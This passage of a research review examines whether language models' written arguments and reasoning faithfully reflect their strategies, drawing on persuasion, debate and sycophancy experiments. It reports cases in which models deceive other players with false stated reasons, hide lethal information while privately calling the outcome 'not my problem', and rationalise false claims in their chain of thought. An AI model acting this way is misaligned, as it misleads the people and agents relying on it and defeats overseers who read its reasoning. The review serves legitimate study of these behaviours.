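In Hu's main example, the system has to argue that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. According to the audience description, readers will dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so the plan starts with a definition. The system also starts the finished argument with a definition, then denies that these are "marketing phrases" and lists features such as automatic emergency braking. Hu concludes that the argument faithfully follows its plan.

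That check covers only one successful case, while the wider evidence comes from removing components. Arguments did worse in comparisons without the audience description, and worse still without the plan, so both affected the text in some way. But a lower rating does not show that the text used the plan's strategy. The final revision mattered even more than the plan and was meant to raise the evaluator's score, so the finished argument reflects factors that the original plan does not mention.

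Even a plan that matches the text perfectly doesn't explain why the planner made its choices. On posts from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, a model playing a sceptical reader rated arguments as less persuasive when they relied more on emotion (a correlation of −0.31). Emotion may have been a poor choice, but the planner also uses more of it when it predicts strong resistance, so the correlation could also arise because the emotional arguments were aimed at the readers who were hardest to persuade.

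### Private notes and public messages

Some experiments give models a place to write that other participants cannot see. If a model's private notes state its real aims, researchers can compare those aims with its public arguments.

*Four Bridges* (2026) provides the clearest contrasts between what models argue and what they write privately. It uses a game in which one player knows that a certain room is deadly. In one run, that player wrote privately that it wanted to steer the others away without revealing what it knew, and that calling its warning a "gut feeling" would be "plausible cover". It then told them it had a gut feeling that the room was risky, which was good advice but a false reason. In another run, Claude Opus 5 recommended that the four players take one room each and called this a simple plan in which nobody had to share. In its private note, it added that whoever took the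 deadly room would die, "but that's not my problem".

In both cases the public argument hid the factor that most influenced its wording. These excerpts were selected, and *Four Bridges* classifies deception without using the private notes, so the excerpts show that such concealment happens but not how often.

Even private reasoning can contain rationalisation. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents that secretly do not want to work with a colleague and so argue for a different division of tasks. One agent first admits in her chain of thought that calling someone strong at a task would contradict her own assessment, but later concludes that this framing is truthful. A researcher who read only the end of that reasoning would think the agent saw nothing false in her message.

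Measurements of the gap between what agents believe and what they argue are hard to interpret. In the trading experiments of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents wrote private comments averaging 83.5 words and public ones averaging 40, and the paper treats the difference as a measure of how much information they held back. But the private comments also served as notes to the agent's future self, so some of the extra words may be record-keeping. The difference grew by 14.8 words when the agents learned the results of earlier experiments, including the finding that public comments made no difference to how well the market pooled information. An agent with nothing to hide might also write shorter public comments after learning that they had no effect.

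*Believed but Not Said* (2026) has a more direct measure, though it concerns the agents being persuaded. In groups with three adversaries, the other agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6 percent of the turns in which they had been exposed to it, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. Anyone judging their views from the discussion alone would have missed most of the cases in which they privately gave the false answer.

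Only one of these experiments involved assigned positions. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy motions on sides that the researchers chose. After each speech, the models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning and explained the bet. The average bet rose from 72.9 after the opening speeches to 83.3 after the closing speeches, and in 61.7 percent of debates both sides' final bets were above 75. The models were evidently confident of winning with positions they had not chosen, but this doesn't show that they agreed with those positions, since a barrister can expect to win for a client she thinks is guilty.

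The notes did not always match the bets. When different models debated, 9.4 percent of the notes containing a numerical estimate disagreed with the bet. When a model debated a copy of itself, the figure was 17.6 percent with private bets and 20.4 percent when the opponent could see them. Prasad and Nguyen suspect that models adjusted their public bets strategically, but the increase is small, and most of the mismatch was present even when bets were private. They compared the notes only with the bets, not with the speeches, so their figures don't show whether a debater's notes would have revealed how it chose its arguments.

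### Probes of persuasion

Probes read information from a model's internal activations, so they might avoid the need to trust what a model writes, depending on whose activations they read. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to detect whether persuasion had succeeded in a conversation, what personality the person being persuaded had, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, with about a hundred examples for each category, but the activations came from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that had only read the conversations.

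These probes also worked on conversations between humans, where the persuader had no activations to probe. They must therefore be detecting something in the text, or in how Llama interprets it, rather than the writer's internal state.

The persuasion probe could track changes during a conversation. In one case, its estimate dropped sharply when someone refused to donate to charity, then rose again when the speakers parted with "Have a nice day!", apparently because it misclassified friendliness as agreement. The strategy probe's probability for credibility appeals peaked where real ones occurred, but it was also fairly high earlier in the same conversation, before any clear appeal.

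Strategy is also hard to label in the first place. The researchers measured how far GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For strategy, κ was 0.33. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore judged the strategy probe by how closely it matched GPT-4. This shows that the probe can imitate GPT-4's labels, which may themselves be wrong. The low agreement is also a reason to be cautious about the labels that Ju and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o, which chose among eleven strategies instead of three.

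The researchers expect probes to be most useful when applied directly to the persuading model. Cox and colleagues' probes, described earlier, used activations from the model that wrote the reasoning, but they predicted its answer rather than its strategy. To test the strategy claim, a probe would have to predict the strategy from the writer's activations before the model writes the words that reveal it. Otherwise the probe might detect only what the text already shows.

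### Flaws that a model recognises but leaves out

An argument can also mislead by omission. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared models' ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones with their ability to write criticisms that point out the flaws. Their measurements suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in their criticisms. Those models are long out of date, so the size of the gap between the two abilities is weak evidence about current models, but the distinction between recognizing a flaw and pointing it out still matters.

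If the writer of the Mercury argument doesn't mention that a planet's orbit does not determine the length of its day, it may have missed the problem, or it may have noticed and left it out. To find out which, the experimenter can ask the same model, in a fresh session, to find the flaw in the argument. If it finds the flaw, the omission was not due to ignorance. The newer evidence from *Trilemma* is more direct, because the admission and the false claim come from the same session. However, it measures a different gap from the one Saunders and colleagues studied, because their models were asked to reveal what they had recognised, while the *Trilemma* agents had a motive to hide it.

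When a writer is assigned a position to argue, the instructions discourage both objections and hedges, so the absence of either is weak evidence that the writer has no doubts.

### A direct test of the strategy claim

Varying the reader, as suggested earlier, is the simplest way to test the strategy claim, because an experimenter can control what the writer knows about its reader. On the planet question, a full test could go like this:

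1. The experimenter tells the writer to defend Mercury, and describes the reader as an astronomer in one session and as a child who loves racing cars in another. Everything else stays the same.
2. In further sessions, the experimenter changes only something irrelevant, such as the reader's name. This shows how much the argument varies for no strategic reason.
3. Someone who does not know which description the writer received records the main points of each argument.
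4. Another judge reads each argument and guesses which reader it was for.
5. The experimenter asks the writer why it chose its points, without mentioning that there was a second description.

If the arguments change more with the description of the reader than with the reader's name, and the judge in step 4 guesses correctly more than half the time, the text contains some information about the writer's strategy. Phrases that address the astronomer directly could make the judge's task too easy, so the experimenter should remove them before the judge reads the text.

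Checking whether the writer's account in step 5 mentions the reader is not enough, because the reader's description is in the prompt and any model can write that it considered its audience. The experimenter should instead measure the correlation φ between real and reported influence, as Cheah and colleagues did for self-explanations. Suppose that changing the reader alters the main point in 80 of 200 questions, and that the writer reports the reader's influence in 60 of those 80 cases but also in 60 of the other 120. φ is then only 0.25. As with self-explanations, the experimenter should also check whether a different model can explain the choice of points just as accurately.

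None of the experiments discussed so far carries out the whole test, though several include parts of it. The earlier study of o3 varied the target and found that the model did not tailor its information to what the target lacked. Hu removed the audience description but recorded ratings, not changes in content. Carro and colleagues came closest, because they changed only the description of the judge, but they recorded its effect on the choice of side. They did not run the debates without the description, so they had no speeches to compare. Running those debates with the sides held fixed, and asking each model afterwards why it argued as it did, would supply most of what is missing.

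## What in an argument moves the model that reads it

A model may give up a correct answer because of the reasons in an argument. It may also respond to the argument's length, how often it states its conclusion, its confident tone or a note about who wrote it. If the reasons had little effect, the changed answer is poor evidence about the writer's reasons. Several experiments therefore vary these features while keeping the question the same.

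### Replacing the reasoning and keeping the message

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, replaced the reasoning of Hunyuan-7B, a small reasoning model from Tencent, with other text, some of it meaningless. They gave the model MMLU questions, each paired with a wrong option, and told it to assume the option was true and persuade others of it. The model wrote a chain of thought, which they call thinking content, and then a message. The target, Qwen2.5-7B, had already answered the question correctly. The researchers then gave it the question and the message, which the prompt attributed to another participant in an experiment, and told it to reply with a single letter.

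The persuasion rate is the share of challenges after which the target adopts the defended option. Otherwise, the target keeps its answer, moves to a third option or gives no valid answer. Every version of the challenge contained the writer's message, and the table shows what else the target saw in each version.

| Text added to the message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The writer's own thinking text | 65.8% |
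| Padding tokens, same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens, same length | 61.6% |
| A sentence stating the conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking text on the same question | 32.4% |

The writer's thinking text raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points, but that figure combines the effects of its content and its length. Padding tokens, which add length without content, raised the rate by 16 points, and random tokens did nearly as well, so most of the gain did not require any reasons.

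The reasons may have had a larger effect than the other 3.5 points, because a thinking text can contain both statements that help the case and statements that damage it. A model told to defend Mercury might write that Mercury orbits fastest, but also that the answer is really Jupiter, and the effects of the two statements could nearly cancel out.

Thinking also did not reliably lead to a more persuasive message. When the writer thought first but the target saw only the message, the average persuasion rate fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that thinking sometimes introduced conflicting content into the message. The large gains came from showing the target the thinking text, which added 21 points on average across the pairs of models they tested on MMLU. They ran the substitutions on only one pair.

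### Length and the stated conclusion

In the appendix, Zhao and colleagues set the length of the added text directly. The table shows the persuasion rate for four of the six lengths they tried. For comparison, the writer's own thinking text averaged 362 tokens.

| Added text | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
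| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

The rate rises with length in every row, which supports their view that length itself causes some of the persuasion. But length can't explain the results in the first column, where twenty padding tokens had almost no effect and twenty tokens of conclusion raised the rate by 16 points over the message alone.

Repetition matters less than the 70.9 percent suggests. In a second control, the researchers kept the total at 362 tokens, stated the conclusion between one and ten times and filled the rest with padding. A single added statement raised the persuasion rate to about 73 percent, and the rate stayed between 72 and 75 percent however often the sentence appeared and wherever it stood.

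It is less clear why meaningless tokens should persuade a model at all. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to length bias, a tendency to treat longer responses as more convincing. Another possibility is that the padding tokens confuse the target, which might then copy the last answer it saw. Developers use these tokens to bring texts to equal length and normally have the model ignore them, so hundreds of them in the middle of a prompt are unusual input. Putting the same padding before the question would help to distinguish the two explanations, because it would lengthen the prompt without lengthening the argument.

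The layout of the options may also have affected persuasion, since the correct answer was always A and the defended one always D. When the researchers reversed the letters, the pattern across models remained but the persuasion rates changed. The differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the rates.

Hunyuan-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are small, older models, but a newer experiment found something similar in the text that supports a model's own answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) showed frontier models a transcript with a moral question, an answer and one line of pushback from a user, then asked them to answer the question again. Each transcript had a control without the pushback. In one part of the study, the answer was either a bare verdict or a verdict with a rationale the same model had written.

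Across nine models, the rationale reduced the effect of a user's contrary opinion by 3.1 points. Filler of the same length that claimed careful deliberation but gave no argument achieved much of that reduction. The argument itself reduced the effect further in only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect is small, and these were moral judgments with no agreed answer, but the result again shows that a rationale's influence doesn't depend only on the quality of its reasons.

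### Another model's reasoning

The last condition in the substitution experiment shows that content does matter. The researchers replaced Hunyuan's thinking text with Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking text on the same question, and the persuasion rate fell to 32.4 percent, 14 points below the rate for the message alone. If the target had responded only to length, the extra text should not have reduced persuasion.

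The fall may have occurred because the substitute contradicted the rest of the message. It does not necessarily show that the original text contained Hunyuan's real reasons and that a substitute could not replace them. Suppose Hunyuan argues that Mercury has the shortest day because it orbits fastest, and the substitute text from Gemini includes the fact that Mercury turns very slowly. The target then has a reason to keep its answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to flawed or contradictory reasoning. They also did not match the substitute's length, though they had matched the padding's.

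Hunyuan's own text would fit its message better than a substitute even if it was unfaithful, because the same model wrote both in one session to defend the same assigned answer. To separate the effect of this fit from that of authorship, researchers could compare a substitute from Gemini that supports the same option with the same points against a second text from Hunyuan that makes different points. If the persuasion rate depended on the points rather than the author, consistency between text and message would explain the original result. If it depended on the author, that would show only that the target responds to something in Hunyuan's writing, which need not accurately record Hunyuan's reasoning.

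### Attention to the conclusion

Zhao and colleagues also examined the target's *attention weights*, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at the current one. In a worked example, each token of the argument's conclusion received 0.63 percent of the attention in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.03 percent for each token of the explanation. When the researchers hid the conclusion but left the explanation visible, the target no longer changed its answer. They conclude that the target relies more on confident cues than on the reasoning.

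They call both analyses diagnostic rather than mechanistic, because attention does not establish cause and because masking can remove the words that name the option. The second caveat is serious because without those words the target lacks the information it needs to adopt the answer the argument defends, whether or not it was following the reasons. The attention figures are also averages per token, so an explanation 21 times as long as the conclusion would receive about the same total attention.

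One example in the paper suggests that a target can take up the reasons in an argument. The question asks which animals' influenza viruses have caused most pandemics, and the writer defends the answer "humans" by arguing that a virus becomes pandemic only once it spreads between people. The target's chain of thought repeats this point and the writer's examples before it settles on humans. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models often fail to report what changed their answers, so the repetition doesn't prove that this point was decisive. The attention analysis doesn't show that it was irrelevant, either.

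### Full, truncated and answer-only rebuttals

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, removed reasoning instead of replacing it. They gave eight models questions from five multiple-choice tests and, where two models disagreed, used one model's chain of thought to challenge the other. Each rebuttal therefore supported the answer its writer had reached, rather than an assigned position.

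The full rebuttal contained the whole chain of thought. For the truncated rebuttal, the researchers replaced half of the sentences with an ellipsis. The answer-only rebuttal gave just the answer's letter. They also tried short, casual challenges. The table shows how often the targets adopted the challenger's answer.

| Challenge | All cases | Target initially correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full rebuttal | 56.1% | 45.2% |
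| Truncated rebuttal | 43.3% | 34.3% |
| Answer-only rebuttal | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is X." | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| "The answer should be X." | 84.5% | 75.7% |

The first three rows suggest that more reasoning makes a rebuttal more persuasive, and the order was the same for every model. However, the rebuttal in the last row, "The answer should be X", succeeded 60 points more often than the answer-only rebuttal, though it contains no more information. It also succeeded much more often than the full chain of thought.

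The wording of the prompts probably explains much of that gap. Under the answer-only prompt, the target had to assess "the following reasoning" but received only a letter, and then had to take its own earlier analysis into account. With no reasoning to assess, a model has good grounds to keep its answer. "The answer should be X" includes no request for assessment, and a model could read it as a correction or an instruction. The 24.1 percent may therefore understate how much a bare answer can influence a model, which would make the contribution of the reasoning look larger than it is.

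How the argument is presented to the target also matters. Kim and Khashabi found that models chose the challenger's answer in 43.6 percent of cases on average when shown both answers side by side and asked to judge between them, compared with 56.1 percent when the same text arrived as a user's rebuttal. When Llama-3.3-70B's first answer was correct, it chose the challenger's answer 43.4 percent of the time as a judge and 80.3 percent after a rebuttal. GPT-4o mini was the only exception. Many of the flips after a full rebuttal would therefore not have happened if the model had compared the two arguments directly.

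The quality of the reasoning also had some influence. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both sides of 319 disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the original answer when the target accepted it and 2.58 points lower when the target did not. The difference is statistically significant, but the scores overlapped widely, with standard deviations of 6 to 7 points. In about half of the disagreements in the study, the target was wrong and the challenger right, so Gemini's scores may partly reflect which answer was correct.

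### Why the results on length differ

Nikeghbal and colleagues varied the length of assigned arguments and found no common pattern across models. Averaged over their seven models, the flip rate was 48.4 percent with one sentence and 50.2 percent with ten. But Qwen3.5-4B flipped 10.5 percentage points more often with the longest arguments than with the shortest, and Qwen3.5-9B 9.5 points more often. The three most stable models flipped slightly less often, though these decreases were within the margin of error. Nikeghbal and colleagues contrast these mixed results with the uniform increase in *Challenging the Evaluator*.

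The two studies varied different things. Even a one-sentence argument in *Who Flips?* had to support the assigned option and reject the others, so the ten-sentence arguments elaborate on a case that is already complete. Kim and Khashabi's rebuttals range from no reasons to a full set, and the larger change, 19.2 points, comes when the first reasons are added. Their truncated rebuttals also differ from short arguments because text is missing from the middle, and the prompt includes a warning to the target model about the missing parts.

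Both experiments tested Llama-3.3-70B, and its results fit this explanation. When its first answer was correct, it adopted the challenger's answer after 34.5 percent of answer-only rebuttals and 80.3 percent of full ones. In *Who Flips?*, a one-sentence argument flipped its answer in 76.6 percent of cases and a ten-sentence argument in 79.3 percent. The questions and measures differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that one sentence of argument has most of the effect of a long argument on this model.

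The disagreement is less likely to arise from the fact that half of the rebuttals in the earlier study were correct. The increase with more reasoning is almost as large when the target started out right and the rebuttal was wrong. Who wrote the arguments and which answers they defended may matter more. Kim and Khashabi used wrong answers that some model had chosen, which are likely to be more tempting. Nikeghbal and colleagues had models defend every wrong option, and a long argument for an implausible one gives a strong target more errors to find.

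The length effect in *Reasoning or Rambling?* comes from another design, in which the added text contained no new argument and the target had to answer with a single letter. The targets in *Who Flips?* could write before answering, which seems to help a target resist. Zhao and colleagues found that turning on a target's thinking mode lowered the persuasion rate by 10.4 points on average when the writer's thinking text was visible. Their main target was also a small Qwen model, and the two smallest Qwen models were the most sensitive to length in *Who Flips?*.

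### Confident wording and unsettled answers

Nikeghbal and colleagues found that confident wording was associated with fewer flips, even though "The answer should be X" worked so well. They counted expressions such as "clearly", "undoubtedly" and "therefore", and found more of them in the arguments that targets resisted than in those that flipped them.

Nikeghbal and colleagues present this result as a correlation, and it does not show that confident wording makes an argument less persuasive. The list includes "therefore", "thus" and "hence", which are common in mathematical arguments, and targets flipped least often in mathematics. The instructions also forbade hedges, so all the arguments compared were assertive.

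Huang and Zhang varied how confidently users expressed the opposite opinion, using three levels, and the effect did not grow steadily with confidence. It mattered more whether the user stated an opinion or merely disputed the answer, and which of the two was more persuasive depended on the model. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control after a fairly confident opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a hedged objection. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 points after the opinion and 21.7 points after the objection.

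How consistently the target answered beforehand made a larger difference. Huang and Zhang first asked each model every moral question 21 times. When at least four of those answers differed from the majority, a fairly confident opinion from the user had an effect almost 40 points larger than when all 21 agreed. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 points more often than in the control. On the ten questions where its answers were most divided, the difference was 91.7 points.

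Nikeghbal and colleagues saw a weaker sign of the same thing. Targets that later changed their answers had used more hedges in their first answers, although those answers were correct. So an argument's success can depend on uncertainty the target already had. When writer and target are the same model, the writer might share that uncertainty, but the argument need not express it, and any argument for the other answer might have been enough to change the target's answer.

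### The note that names the target as author

In *Who Flips?*, the self-attribution note, which names the target model as the argument's author, raised flip rates by 7.1 points on average. The increase varied by model, as the table shows.

| Model | Anonymous | With the note | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
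| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

The small change for Llama-3.1-8B means little, because that model kept only 2.7 percent of its answers even without the note. For Qwen3.5-4B, the increase equals about half of the answers it kept without the note.

This could look like support for the self-persuasion claim, but the experiment does not test whether models respond to their own reasoning. The target had written the argument in both conditions. If it recognised its own style or its own line of thought, it could do so without the note as well, and the resulting flips would appear in both columns. The subtraction removes them:

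change = F(own text, with note) − F(own text, without note)

Researchers could test whether the note about authorship has to be true to have its effect by attaching it to another model's argument. If flips rose as much as they do when the note is true, the effect would not depend on who actually wrote the argument.

There is little reason to think the targets would have noticed such a false note. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models failed to identify their own text reliably, and they did hardly better than chance when naming which of ten models had written a passage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that some models recognised their own output more often than chance, though another study found no consistent ability.

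Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that the note appeals to self-consistency, since a model may be inclined to defer to its own supposed earlier reasoning. The note also gives, or appears to give, the target new information. A model that has just answered Jupiter is told that it argued for Mercury on another occasion, and might reasonably take this as a sign that it is unsure about the question. A note that named another model as the author would help separate deference to oneself from the effect of a second opinion.

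Labels saying who wrote a text affect models more in some tasks than in others. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), telling models who had written a piece of insecure code typically changed their ratings by less than half a point out of ten, although the ratings shifted a great deal when the conversation showed the code as the model's own earlier output. But in debates among several models, *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found that hiding who had written each response reduced both undue deference and overconfidence.

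### People and models as readers

Plausibility depends on the reader, so an argument that changes a model's answer might not persuade a person. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared models with people using ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that changed it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models then played the part of the poster and judged each reply separately.

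The models agreed only slightly with the real posters. Their judgments matched the posters' between 54 percent of the time for GPT-4o mini (Cohen's kappa 0.079) and 59 percent for GPT-5.5 (kappa 0.178). Guessing would match 50 percent of the time, because exactly half of the replies had succeeded. The models agreed considerably more with one another than with the posters.

People and models were both more likely to accept longer replies and replies with links. A preference for length is therefore not unique to models, although longer forum replies usually also contain more substance. Replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's persuaded people more often but models less often. Assertive wording had a small positive effect on people and no clear effect on models.

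Models were also less receptive to emotion than people were. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed the view of 41.7 percent of the posters, but the models accepted only 24.3 percent of these replies on average. Such replies made up 1 percent of the collection, or around 60, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Appeals to credibility, when combined with other appeals, worked better on models than on people.

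Low agreement does not by itself show that models read arguments in an inhuman way. The human verdict came from one person, whose values and history the models did not know, and Chen and colleagues do not report how well another person would have predicted it. The models' judgments also depended on the role they were given. When they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight accepted fewer replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of wrongly predicted persuasion fell from 37.6 to 8.6 percent of all judgments. The opposite effects of novelty are harder to dismiss because they are patterns over thousands of replies, not disagreements about a single poster.

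People wrote those replies for other people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* is closer to the present question because it gave people and 17 models the same assigned arguments, written by GPT-4o. Both groups rated the plausibility of an answer to a common-sense question from 1 to 5. Arguments for a wrong answer raised people's ratings by about half a point and models' by 0.8 to 1.0. Arguments for the correct answer raised models' ratings by 0.25 to 0.42 points but lowered people's by 0.26 on one test and 0.44 on the other.

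The researchers suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. Calling an answer "plausible" may imply that it is only plausible. The comparison is imperfect because the human ratings without an argument came from an earlier study, and high ratings have more room to fall than to rise. But the models also rated the correct answers highly at first, and their ratings went up.

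## What success against other models shows about the writer

When an argument changes the answers of models that did not write it, its success cannot depend only on how well it suits its writer. Researchers have given models chains of thought and assigned arguments written by other models, and the results also allow a rough test of the self-persuasion claim.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

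*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tested whether one model's chain of thought leads other models to the same answer. The researchers used five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. After one model wrote a chain of thought, OpenAI's o4-mini deleted any sentences that stated the answer. The researchers then gave the rest to another model in place of its own reasoning and asked it for an answer.

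The researchers measured how often two models gave the same answer. This agreement rose from a baseline of 25 percent to as much as 66 percent when the models shared a chain of thought, written either by one model or by several taking turns to add sentences. A single model agreed with itself in only 20 to about 50 percent of cases when the researchers changed how it sampled its reasoning.

Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. Average accuracy did not exceed 41 percent in any condition, so on average two models could both be right in at most 41 percent of cases. At 66 percent agreement, they must have given the same wrong answer in at least 25 percent of cases. Poor reasoning also misled better models. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45 percent of the questions correctly with no written reasoning, but only 24 percent after it received the smallest model's reasoning chains.

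Deleting the stated answers makes these results more informative, but when the problem is a calculation, the remaining text may still include every step except the last. Four of the five models also derive from Qwen models, so they may share habits that make one another's reasoning easy to follow.

### Why transfer is not faithfulness

Pal and colleagues describe transfer between models as related to faithfulness but different from it. A rationale can have either property without the other. Suppose a model wrote the Catalan numbers with ten added to each, the private code in Levy and colleagues' example. Its chain would contain the numbers it relied on, but a second model that did not know the code would report 52 instead of 42. Conversely, Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 does not match the computation researchers traced, but any model that carried the 1 as described would also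 get 95.

Transfer seems closer to plausibility. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated chains of thought produced in four ways. Their ratings rose more clearly with agreement between models than with accuracy, but four kinds of chain are too few to establish a correlation. A training experiment gives firmer evidence that agreement can rise without accuracy. After reinforcement learning on the medical task, a small DeepSeek model's chains produced 39 percent agreement among five other models, up from 11 percent, while those models' accuracy stayed at about 30 percent. With a Llama model, both agreement and accuracy rose.

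Pairs of models also agreed more often when one of them had written the chain than when neither had. This is weak evidence for the self-persuasion claim, because the writer would probably have reached that answer anyway. Suppose the writer always gives the answer its chain leads to, and every other model independently gives it 80 percent of the time. The writer and another model then agree on that answer 80 percent of the time, while two other models both give it only 64 percent of the time. A fair test needs text that supports an answer the writer would not otherwise give.

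### Own arguments and other models' arguments

Nikeghbal and colleagues ran such a comparison with assigned arguments. They showed each of their seven target models ten-sentence arguments for wrong options, written by the target or by one of the other six. They didn't tell the target who had written each argument.

| Target | Flip rate, own arguments | Flip rate, other models' arguments | Difference in points |
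|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.8% | 99.0% | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.3% | 83.3% | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.9% | 61.7% | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 48.8% | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.3% | 15.5% | −5.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.7% | 18.1% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 15.7% | 13.6% | −2.1 |
| Mean | 50.2% | 48.6% | −1.6 |

Three models flipped more often after other models' arguments and four after their own, although the difference for Qwen3.5-35B was not statistically significant.

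The results in these rows still partly reflect differences in writing skill. An invented example with two models shows how this can mislead. In the first two columns of figures, A's arguments are 20 points more effective than B's on either target. In the last two, each model's own arguments have an extra 10-point effect on it.

| Writer | Flips A | Flips B | Flips A, with extra effect | Flips B, with extra effect |
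|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 30% | 70% |

Without the extra effect, A flips 20 points more often after its own arguments than after B's because A writes better arguments. That gap could be mistaken for A persuading itself. With the extra effect, B still flips more often after A's arguments (80 percent) than after its own (70 percent), so B's flip rates alone would not reveal the effect.

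The effect appears on the diagonal of such a table, which runs from A's arguments against A to B's arguments against B. Averaging the diagonal and subtracting the average of the other cells isolates it:

extra effect = mean(own arguments) − mean(other models' arguments)

In the last two columns, the difference is 65 − 55 = 10 points. The subtraction removes differences in skill because each model contributes equally to both averages, as a writer and as a target.

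The same two averages, taken from the bottom row of the real table, give an extra effect of 50.2 − 48.6 = 1.6 points, in the direction that the self-persuasion claim predicts. This is weak support, because Qwen3.5-4B alone contributes about 1.5 of the 1.6 points, and a different choice of models could easily have removed or reversed the effect. The calculation also assumes that a better argument adds the same number of points for every target, which cannot be true of a model that already flips 97 percent of the time. And because the models differed in which options they refused to argue for, the averages do not cover the same set of arguments.

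Nikeghbal and colleagues also estimated that the choice of target explains 76.7 percent of the variation in flip rates, the writer 12.0 percent and the subject of the question 9.3 percent. A flip is therefore much better evidence about the model that changed its answer than about the model that wrote the argument. These estimates cover only arguments written by other models, so they cannot show whether a model's own arguments have an extra effect on it.

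### Writers that their own arguments rarely persuade

The most stable models also wrote the most successful challenges. GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma-4-26B each flipped other models at least 57 percent of the time on average, while other models flipped them at most 18 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B flipped other models 24 percent of the time, and they flipped it 99 percent of the time.

These averages exaggerate the differences in skill, because each writer had a different set of opponents. GPT-5.1's average includes its results against Llama-3.1-8B, which almost any argument flips, but Llama-3.1-8B's own average does not. If all seven models wrote equally effective arguments, the flip rates in the table would still give GPT-5.1 an average of about 54 percent and Llama-3.1-8B about 40 percent. The stable models' arguments therefore seem to be at least 3 points better than average, and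 Llama-3.1-8B's about 16 points worse. The 16-point figure is uncertain, because the paper also reports that no target's flip rate varied by more than 10 points between writers.

Even a modest advantage for the stable models matters, because it means that an argument's effect on other models is not evidence that its writer finds it convincing. GPT-5.1's arguments, for example, often change other models' answers but change its own only 21 percent of the time. Skill alone could explain this pattern. A model that understands why Mercury has a long day may be better at leaving out the facts that would give the answer away, although the experiment does not test this.

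### Choosing the most effective arguments

To build MaxFlip, Nikeghbal and colleagues kept the argument for each question that had flipped the most of their seven models, breaking ties at random. They then compared each model's flip rate on these arguments with its flip rate on its own arguments. The rate was 11.3 points higher on average with MaxFlip, and rose by 23.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B, from 45.8 to 69.4 percent. GPT-5.1's increase of 2.4 points was not statistically significant.

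The researchers selected the arguments on the same seven models whose gains they report, so the gains are a poor guide to how MaxFlip would affect a new model. With seven writers and three wrong options, there are up to 21 arguments to choose from on each question. Suppose all 21 are equally good, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of flipping any given model. The argument that happens to flip the most models will flip about 5.9 of the seven on average, or 84 percent, but it would still have only a 50 percent chance of flipping an eighth model.

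Real flips are not independent, since a model that is unsure about a question may change its answer in response to many of the arguments. So the example does not show how much of the 23.6 points is due to selection. Running the same seven models again would not show it either, because at temperature 0 they would mostly repeat their earlier answers. A better test would use six models to choose the arguments, measure the flip rate of the seventh, and repeat with each model left out in turn.

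The ordinary flip rate averages over all three wrong options, but MaxFlip keeps only one, usually a tempting one. Part of the gain could therefore come from the choice of option, even if the selected arguments were no better written. Comparing MaxFlip with the best of a single writer's three arguments would show how much pooling several writers adds.

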